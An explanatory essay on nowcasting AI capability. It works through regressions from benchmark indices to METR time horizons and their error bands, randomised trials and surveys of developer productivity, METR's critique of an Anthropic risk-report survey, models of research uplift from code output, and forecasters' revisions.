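### From the index to a time horizon

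For the second step, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. They used about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested the line on the rest. The result was:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, compared with METR's original 138. The horizon depends exponentially on the index, so an error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by about 45%.

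The line had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Individual benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75, and the median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified tests the same kind of work as METR's suite, but its R² was negative, meaning that its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average. The hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached 0.97, but Ho and colleagues warn that only about ten models had both scores, and that a high correlation is much easier to get with so few.

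### An R² of 0.90 and a fourteenfold error band

A small hindcast shows how serious that problem is. Suppose it is November 2025, and Anthropic has just released Claude Opus 4.5. The table lists six earlier models with their scores on the Epoch AI index and their horizons on METR's original suite, several of them from tdo's comparison. The last column shows the horizon predicted by a least-squares line through the six points.

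| Model | ECI | METR horizon (minutes) | Fitted horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 80 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 39 | 79 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 94 | 85 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 110 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138 | 130 |

The fitted line, log₂(horizon in minutes) = −21.06 + 0.1872 · ECI, has an R² of 0.90. The predicted horizon doubles with every 5.3-point increase in ECI. Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 149.93, which gives a nowcast of 129 minutes.

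The models in the table typically fall 0.61 doublings from the line. For a new model at Opus 4.5's position, the standard error is 0.69 doublings, and with only six models the multiplier for a 95% band is 2.78. The band therefore extends 1.92 doublings on either side of the nowcast, from 34 minutes to just over eight hours. METR's first figure for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, which is inside the band but more than twice the nowcast.

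R² can be high even though the band is wide because R² compares the errors with the total spread of the data, and most of that spread comes from GPT-4, which is far below the other five models. Without GPT-4, R² falls to 0.25, although the typical error hardly changes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro instead raises R² to 0.99, changes the nowcast to 156 minutes and narrows the band to between 1.3 and 5.1 hours, but the only reason to remove Gemini is that it fits badly. Even without Gemini, the top of the band is almost four times the bottom, and METR's revised figure for Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, is above it.

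These bands omit two further sources of error. The regression treats the index as exact, but Epoch's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 146.6 to 152.6, a range equivalent to 1.1 doublings. The ECI scores in the table also come from a later vintage than November 2025, so this is a "pseudo" real-time test, like Giannone and colleagues' test of GDP.

The band is even wider for the newest models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI. From that score, the six-model line predicts 49 hours, with a band from about five hours to 450. METR's figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models is inside that band, but so is almost any plausible figure. The comparison is also loose because Epoch has changed its method and METR has changed its tasks.

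### The published predictions and METR's figures

Several people have published predictions of models' time horizons before METR reported them. Epoch made three in December 2025 from a regression with an R² of 0.92, according to the AI news writer Eseandre Mordi. In February 2026 an independent analyst polled Twitter followers about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, fitted a version of the ECI to the two models' published scores, and then made a personal guess. In April a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch used the AECI in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026). On 20 February *AGI Progress Journal* recorded METR's first figures as 394 minutes for GPT-5.2, 870 for Opus 4.6 and 390 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

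| Model and success rate | Basis of the prediction | Predicted | METR's first figure | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | ECI regression | 4.9 h | about 4 h | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, 50% | ECI regression | 3.5 h | 6.6 h | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | ECI regression | 2.6 h | 4.8 h | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Poll of followers | 7.9 h | 14.5 h | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Analyst's guess | 8.7 h | 14.5 h | −0.7 |
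| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | Poll of followers | 8.7 h | 6.5 h | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | Analyst's guess | 8.25 h | 6.5 h | +0.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% | AECI regression | 40.3 h | at least 16 h (early version) | unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | AECI regression | 5.5 h | 3.1 h (early version) | +0.8 |

Most of these predictions were within a factor of two, but extrapolating the trend alone did at least as well. In December 2025, a forecaster could have extrapolated from GPT-5's original horizon of 138 minutes to each new model's release date. With a doubling time of 165 days, METR's estimate on the original suite for models since 2023, the average error for the three models Epoch covered would have been about 0.4 doublings, compared with 0.7 for Epoch's predictions. Even with the slower seven-month doubling time from METR's first paper, the average error would have been 0.6.

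The February predictions were also no better than the trend. Extrapolating eight weeks from GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours gives between 8.8 and 10.2 hours for both new models, depending on the doubling time. The average error is a little under 0.6 doublings, practically the same as for the analyst's guesses. So far, using the models' own scores has made predictions little or no more accurate than using the trend alone. This could easily change, since there are only five models, and none of them broke sharply from the trend, which is when a nowcast should be most useful.

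The errors also depend on the choice of METR figure. After the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, METR put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. This reduced the error in the analyst's estimate of 8.7 hours from 0.7 doublings to less than 0.5. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. That figure is equally reasonable to use, and the poll's estimate of 7.9 hours would have been very close to it.

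Predicting a time horizon from published scores requires four assumptions. A single underlying capability must drive results on both the ordinary benchmarks and METR's tasks. The published scores must be representative of everything the model can do. The line relating index to horizon must still hold at the frontier, beyond most of the models used to fit it. The scores and METR's figure must come from the same version of the model.

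### Is one capability number enough?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest counterexample. METR estimated its horizon at 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. Epoch lists three versions with ECI scores from 142.5 to 146.2, which puts Gemini roughly level with Opus 4 or well above it, depending on the version. If one number determined all results, only measurement error could make the horizons of Gemini and Opus 4 differ by a factor of two.

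Epoch's December predictions had the same problem. They ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, GPT-5.2 second and Opus 4.5 last, but on METR's tasks GPT-5.2 came first, Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro last. Ho and colleagues had already seen a likely reason in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, while Gemini models did the reverse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images and other media. A general index includes both kinds of skill, but METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks.

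Eight models are too few to correct the predictions for each developer's past errors. In the February analyst's regression, Anthropic's models had slightly shorter horizons than predicted, and several of OpenAI's had longer ones. The analyst took this as a reason to lower the prediction for Opus 4.6. METR then measured a horizon far above the prediction for Opus 4.6 and one below the prediction for OpenAI's model.

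Another option is to use an indicator that resembles the target more closely. *WeirdML Time Horizons* derives horizons from a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, using an AI model's estimates of how long people would need to solve them. It puts GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's revised figure. Dividing by the same factor gives 5.5 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 7.5 for GPT-5.2 and 9.3 for Opus 4.6. All three are within half a doubling of METR's current figures, a better result than the ECI regression's. But this is a hindcast, and a similar subject does not guarantee a good indicator, as the failure of SWE-bench Verified as a predictor shows.

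The AECI avoids part of the problem because all the models in the regression come from one company and probably have similar strengths. That may be why its R² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99. But even with an R² of 0.99, a prediction can be off by a factor of two, as the five-model version of the worked example showed.

### Which scores the developer publishes

In the invented example above, the new model scored 80% on one benchmark and 30% on a harder one. With both scores, Ho and colleagues' formula predicts a horizon of 3.6 hours. The prediction rises to 4.3 hours if the developer publishes only the 80%, and falls to 2.3 hours if it publishes only the 30%. Because the developer decides which scores the analyst sees, the nowcast can be biased even when every published score is accurate.

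The February 2026 predictions covered Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI released almost simultaneously with scores on different benchmarks. To include both models, the analyst added four newer tests to the ECI and kept ten benchmarks in total. The analyst then fitted the regression to eight models that METR had measured, giving up to twice as much weight to the most capable ones.

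Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, was the only benchmark for which the analyst had scores for both models. Codex led 65% to 63%. But Anthropic had also published a very high score for Opus on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that the fitted index rated as the hardest benchmark. That one result lifted Opus's predicted horizon far above Codex's. The analyst did not trust this prediction, because Anthropic had published nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult software test, and both companies had an incentive to show the benchmarks on which they beat the other. The analyst's own guesses were therefore lower and closer together than the statistical model's predictions.

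Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many scores, at least one of them weak. Its score on ARC-AGI-2 was so high that the refitted index rated that benchmark as easier than before, and SWE-Bench Pro as harder. Opus's best result now counted for less and Codex's result on SWE-Bench Pro for more, so Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus even though nothing about either model had changed. Gemini led both with a predicted 11 hours. Ho and colleagues had warned about the cause, which is that few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Most of the scores therefore lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

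In METR's figures, Opus's horizon was more than twice as long as Codex's. So the first fit ranked the two models correctly, but the later fit, which used more data, did not. It was reasonable to suspect selective publication, but the published scores didn't show how much to correct for it.

A company's own index also depends on which tests go into it. Anthropic used 25 evaluations for its earlier AECI values and only 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026) repeated the regression on the new values, and the predictions for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours at 50% success and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours at 80%. The prediction for Opus 4.7 fell from 18.8 to 15.4 hours. The change in the index alone lowered these predictions by about a sixth. Anthropic's first AECI chart also mislabelled the model with 130 points as the October 2024 version of Claude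 3.5 Sonnet. On Epoch's scale, the original June version has that score.

### Whether the link holds at the frontier

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, which is a reason to doubt that the relationship between index and log horizon is a straight line. A line fitted using models in that range should be too steep for later models, so its predictions for them should be too high.

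Yet the horizons Epoch predicted for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were too low. A change in METR's task suite explains part of the error for GPT-5.2. Epoch's regression predated the January 2026 suite that METR used to measure GPT-5.2. METR (2026) found that the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, and a similar shift for GPT-5.2 would account for about two-thirds of the error. The new suite cannot explain the error for Opus 4.5, because METR first measured that model on the old one.

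The predicted 50% horizon for Mythos Preview, 40.3 hours, was longer than any task in METR's suite. The consultant pointed out beforehand that METR would not be able to confirm such a value and proposed the 80% horizon as the real test. METR's result for the 50% horizon was above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, so it ruled out very little.

The 80% horizon can be checked, but it depends heavily on the shape of METR's curve. Under METR's usual logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this on Opus 4.6 by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. For recent models,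 other reasonable curves can raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. An increase that large would cover the whole gap between the 5.5 hours predicted for Mythos Preview and METR's 3 hours 6 minutes.

### Which version METR tested

The consultant instead attributes that gap to differences between two versions of Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version from February or March 2026, while Anthropic calculated the AECI for the version it launched on 7 April. The UK AI Security Institute compared the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests and found a substantial difference. A similar difference in software engineering seems plausible, but METR has not published a horizon for the launch version, so the prediction remains untested.

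The gap looks rather large for a version difference alone. At the pace METR reported in November, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, going from 3.1 to 5.5 hours would take about three months, but the two versions were only one or two months apart. Going from 3.1 hours to the refitted prediction of 4.6 would take two months, which is easier to believe, but the refit came after METR's result. Late training can also improve a model faster than the industry's average pace, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

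Mismatched versions will probably remain a problem, because companies give outside testers access before launch. METR (2026) again tested an early version when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September. It judged that version a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The settings can also differ. Epoch's ECI score for GPT-5.2 is for "xhigh" reasoning effort, but METR used the lower "high" setting. This difference should have made the predicted horizon too long, so it cannot explain why the prediction was too short.

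### Predictions from a description alone

All these methods need at least a few scores for the new model. In *Look Before You Leap* (2025), part of a line of work known as anticipatory evaluation, Park, Mendes and colleagues tried to predict scores without any. They gave language models a written description of a benchmark and the planned test, with identifying details removed, and asked them to predict the score. The models could search the research literature but not the paper that reported the result. On tests scored by accuracy, their most confident predictions were off by about nine percentage points on average.

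A prediction with an error of nine points can help a researcher decide whether a planned benchmark will be far too easy or far too hard, but the error is much too large for comparing the leading models. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were two points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but METR's first estimates of their time horizons differed by a factor of more than two.

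## What practitioners' own reports say about capability

A nowcast built on published scores depends on which tests the developer chose to run. Programmers and researchers who try a new model on their own work are another source of evidence, and many describe their results within days, well before METR publishes a time horizon. Some post an anecdote about one task. Others answer surveys about uplift, which is how much faster or more productive a person is with AI than without it. Forecasters form an overall judgement from many such accounts, usually alongside benchmark results.

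An anecdote can document a success at a task longer or messier than any in a benchmark. In early 2026, for example, Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. One real success proves that AI can do such a task, but it can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many failed attempts went unreported.

Surveys can cover a person's whole job, including important parts that no program can score. In a study from March 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster can also weigh evidence that has no common unit, such as a surprising demonstration, a benchmark result and a colleague's complaint, but outsiders can't check how much weight the forecaster gives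 each piece.

Survey answers are the easiest of these reports to test, because researchers can measure uplift in an experiment.

### Perceived speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen developers in the trial regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for a mean of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

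The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mainly worked in the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
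| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers estimated that AI reduced the time they needed by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and a nowcast of uplift based on their answers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

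METR's study is the best case against using practitioners' reports as evidence of capability, because the developers misjudged the difference AI made, which is exactly what people estimate in a survey about uplift. Poor timekeeping doesn't explain the error. The developers also supplied the completion times, writing down their hours after each task, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with those times, so they had a fair idea of how long a task would take.

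Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Typing less may well have made them feel faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the results don't rule out large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also long out of date, so the measured slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a problem for anyone who relies on surveys.

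### When developers won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to try to repeat the measurement with newer tools, which it described the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

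The estimate for the original group changed from 19% slower to 18% faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as essentially unchanged.

METR considers even the new figures unreliable, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

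The tasks missing from the trial are mostly those on which developers expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, supports this. It found a speedup of 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially faster with AI. Developers may misjudge how much AI helps, but they seem to have some idea of which tasks it helps with more.

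Some developers also found it harder to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

METR concluded, largely from conversations with participants, that developers were probably getting a larger speedup than in early 2025, but it called its data only "very weak evidence" for how much larger. It was thus using informal reports to check the experiment, the reverse of what it did in the first trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that recent models cause "material acceleration".

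The redesigns METR is considering each have drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding their own, but would make the work less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, although that would make it even harder to recruit the people who depend on AI most.

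### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Another approach avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In a research note, METR (2026) used the records that coding agents produce as people work with them. The data were 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. For each person and day, the note calculates:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

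To measure the time people spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR used one language model to shorten each transcript and another, GPT-5, to judge how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

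If someone typed messages in 12 windows, which count as two hours, and GPT-5 estimated that the results would have taken eight hours unaided, the factor would be 8/2 = 4. The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others usually ran little more than one.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by its staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. That is accurate enough to tell a factor of 2 from a factor of 20, but not to detect a modest change from one model to the next. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, and every answer was below the estimate based on transcripts.

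METR treats the factor as a soft upper bound on uplift, partly because people don't use coding agents all day. Someone who spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings gets through work that would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5. But they might never have done 16 hours' worth of coding by hand. If a normal day before AI had four hours of coding and four of meetings, the same work would now take one hour plus four, and the uplift would be 8/5 = 1.6. Both calculations are correct, but they use different sets of tasks.

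The second calculation is closer to what most people mean by productivity, and the difference between the two can be large. In a small sample of one staff member's code changes, work they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time the changes would have taken unaided. Epoch AI used language models as judges to make a similar estimate of the human effort behind OpenAI's Codex, and it also calls the implied time savings an upper bound.

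### Surveys of technical workers and AI company staff

In its largest survey, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much faster they did their tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. Faster work can add little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, even though the dashboard matters little to the project.

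The median answer for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value had medians from 1.4x to 2x. On one of them, respondents put their uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. The 1.3x estimate is for a month when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, though the trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value.

The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Dividing the survey answers by that trial's factor of 1.5 would turn a reported 2x into about 1.3x, but it is not known whether the factor holds for other groups, or whether people have become better judges as they have gained experience with AI.

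METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of another two and lacked the information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

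The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. Readers can't tell from the answers alone whether or how much this self-selection affected the results.

Surveys have become important evidence at AI companies because the strongest models now score near the maximum on many tests. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated. METR counted fewer than 20 respondents in each of Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 in a Slack poll for Claude Mythos Preview.

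METR criticised this survey in its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen that answer, although a 45% chance would be alarming in a risk assessment.

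METR also objected to the framing. In the survey, Anthropic told employees that their answers were one of its main inputs in deciding whether a higher safety level applied, and it put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

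METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a way for people to enter any percentage. METR considered the sample size a minor issue. Even a thousand employees choosing "<50%" would not have established that the risk was very low.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The absence of such informal reports is reasonable evidence when a model has many users, some of whom would have been eager to announce such a result. It wouldn't be for a model that only the company's employees can use.

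METR had access to extensive internal data for Anthropic's next risk report, in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What eight times as much code implies

Companies can also count output, which avoids relying on anyone's memory, but the result depends on what they count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined such a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems, but probably closer to 90% of all code if every script that was at all useful was included, even those run only once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes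 80% of its own code* reported that the AI-written share of merged code had passed 80% by May 2026.

The figure for total code is more contentious. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) concluded from this figure that Anthropic's researchers were probably more than twice as productive. He said this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

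Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to describe output that needs two inputs:

research output = (code)^θ × (other work)^(1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of research time that went into coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. He assumes AI doesn't help with the other work, such as thinking and discussing results, so the amount of that work stays the same. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

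This model assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. If the two are like left and right shoes, extra code is nearly useless without more of the rest. If they are like butter and margarine, one can replace the other. Kwa therefore tried a more general model, in which σ measures how easily one replaces the other. Let u be the speedup on coding, U the overall uplift of a researcher and M the increase in code output. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way, then:

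U = ( θ · u^(σ − 1) + 1 − θ )^(1/(σ − 1))

M = u^σ · U^(1 − σ)

Since we know M is 8, we can solve the two equations for u and U at any given σ. At σ = 1, the model reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

| σ | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

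The uplift is nearly the same in all three cases, though they describe very different workplaces. With poor substitutes, AI makes coding so fast that researchers have most of the day for other things. With good substitutes, AI speeds up coding much less, but researchers produce the same amount of code by spending most of their time on it. The close agreement is partly luck, because it occurs only when M is near e² ≈ 7.4. If code output had risen 64-fold, changing σ from 1 to 2 would have raised the uplift from 8x to 17x.

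The uplift is much more sensitive to θ and to the value of the new code. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the simple model gives 8^(1/3) = 2x. With θ at one half, uplift falls to 2x if useful code rose fourfold rather than eightfold. Useful code could rise less than total code if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough central value, leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 2.1x.

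Nate Rush, who helped run that trial, thought a larger correction was plausible. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the useful increase is 8/3 ≈ 2.7x and the uplift is about 1.6x. Code for commercial products raises a similar problem because it can win customers without speeding up research.

Kwa answered the objection about length by pointing to when the increase happened. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, so longer programs can't explain much of the later rise. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about value. People write more code of marginal use when code takes less effort to write, so the amount of such code could have grown over the same months. Kwa's conclusion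 is plausible, but counting lines can't establish it. Anthropic would have to examine what the new code is for.

A 2.83x uplift for researchers would still not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. One proposed formula estimates the pace by raising researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, which gives 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8. Anthropic's statement in April that its acceleration was well short of a doubling therefore conflicts less with Kwa's estimate than it appears to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, in a later assessment inside the company, put the pace at about twice the historical rate.

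### A forecast revised within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the long-run trend continued, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Progress seemed to have been faster recently, so Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

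Within weeks METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally and also looked at the individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. There were also reports of agents building browsers and compilers. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

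This episode is the strongest argument for using informal reports. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that it could barely distinguish a modest advance from a huge one. The anecdotes made the low end of that interval less plausible months before METR had tasks long enough to test it. They needed some discounting, because a compiler has an unusually precise specification and an agent can keep testing its work. Cotra allowed for this, estimating that agents could already do more than 100 hours' worth of work on such projects but not yet on typical tasks in METR's suite.

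Later measurements only partly support Cotra's revision. The January forecast of 24 hours was less than 0.2 doublings away from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, while the revised guess of 100 hours was 1.9 doublings away.

But the two forecasts had different targets. The January forecast was for the longest horizon METR would report, on any tasks. The revised forecast was for the true horizon on tasks like those in the existing suite, and METR's 27 hours comes from new and harder tasks. The pace of progress fits the revised forecast better. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February grows to about 96 hours by the end of December. The ECI also rose faster than Cotra expected. In January, Cotra forecast 169 for the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, though Epoch had changed its method in the meantime. The early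 evidence seems to have correctly indicated that progress was speeding up, but the figure of 100 hours remains unconfirmed.

Cotra's past errors don't suggest a simple way to correct later forecasts. For 2025, Cotra overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark in a forecasting survey but underestimated AI companies' annual revenue, predicting about $17 billion when the reported figure was $30.5 billion. Lowering Cotra's 2026 capability forecasts because of those benchmark results would have made them less accurate.

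Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised their forecasts at about the same time. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. Their reasons included METR's new task suite and its result for Opus 4.6, which had also persuaded Cotra. The three forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same noisy measurement influenced them all.

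## What usage and revenue data say about capability

Usage and revenue data record how much people use a model and what they pay for it. Unlike surveys, they don't rely on people's opinions of the model or their guesses about how much faster it made them. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), calls revenue a favourite benchmark because it is "the hardest to game".

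The argument from use to capability has three premises:

1. People pay for an AI system to the extent that it does useful work for them.
2. When a better system appears, they switch to it quickly.
3. Nothing else that affects use or spending changes at the same time.

If all three were true, a jump in spending on a model would reveal both when its capability rose and by how much.

### What each source counts

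AI developers have the most detailed usage data. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with Claude by task and purpose. Anthropic sampled one week in February for the March edition (Anthropic, 2026) and every day for the June edition (Anthropic, 2026). The index covers Anthropic's own products and requests that software developers send directly to the company, but not customers who reach Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon. Those customers brought in half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Outside researchers can rarely fill such gaps. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, AI companies' reports often answer their own questions, and public datasets lean towards casual use.

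OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, publishes counts of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The counts show changes in use within days and measure rival companies' models the same way, but they miss use bought directly from an AI company or through a chat subscription. Tokens are also a poor measure of value. In Anthropic's June data, work typical of better-paid occupations generally used more tokens, but pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many as statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn about three times as much.

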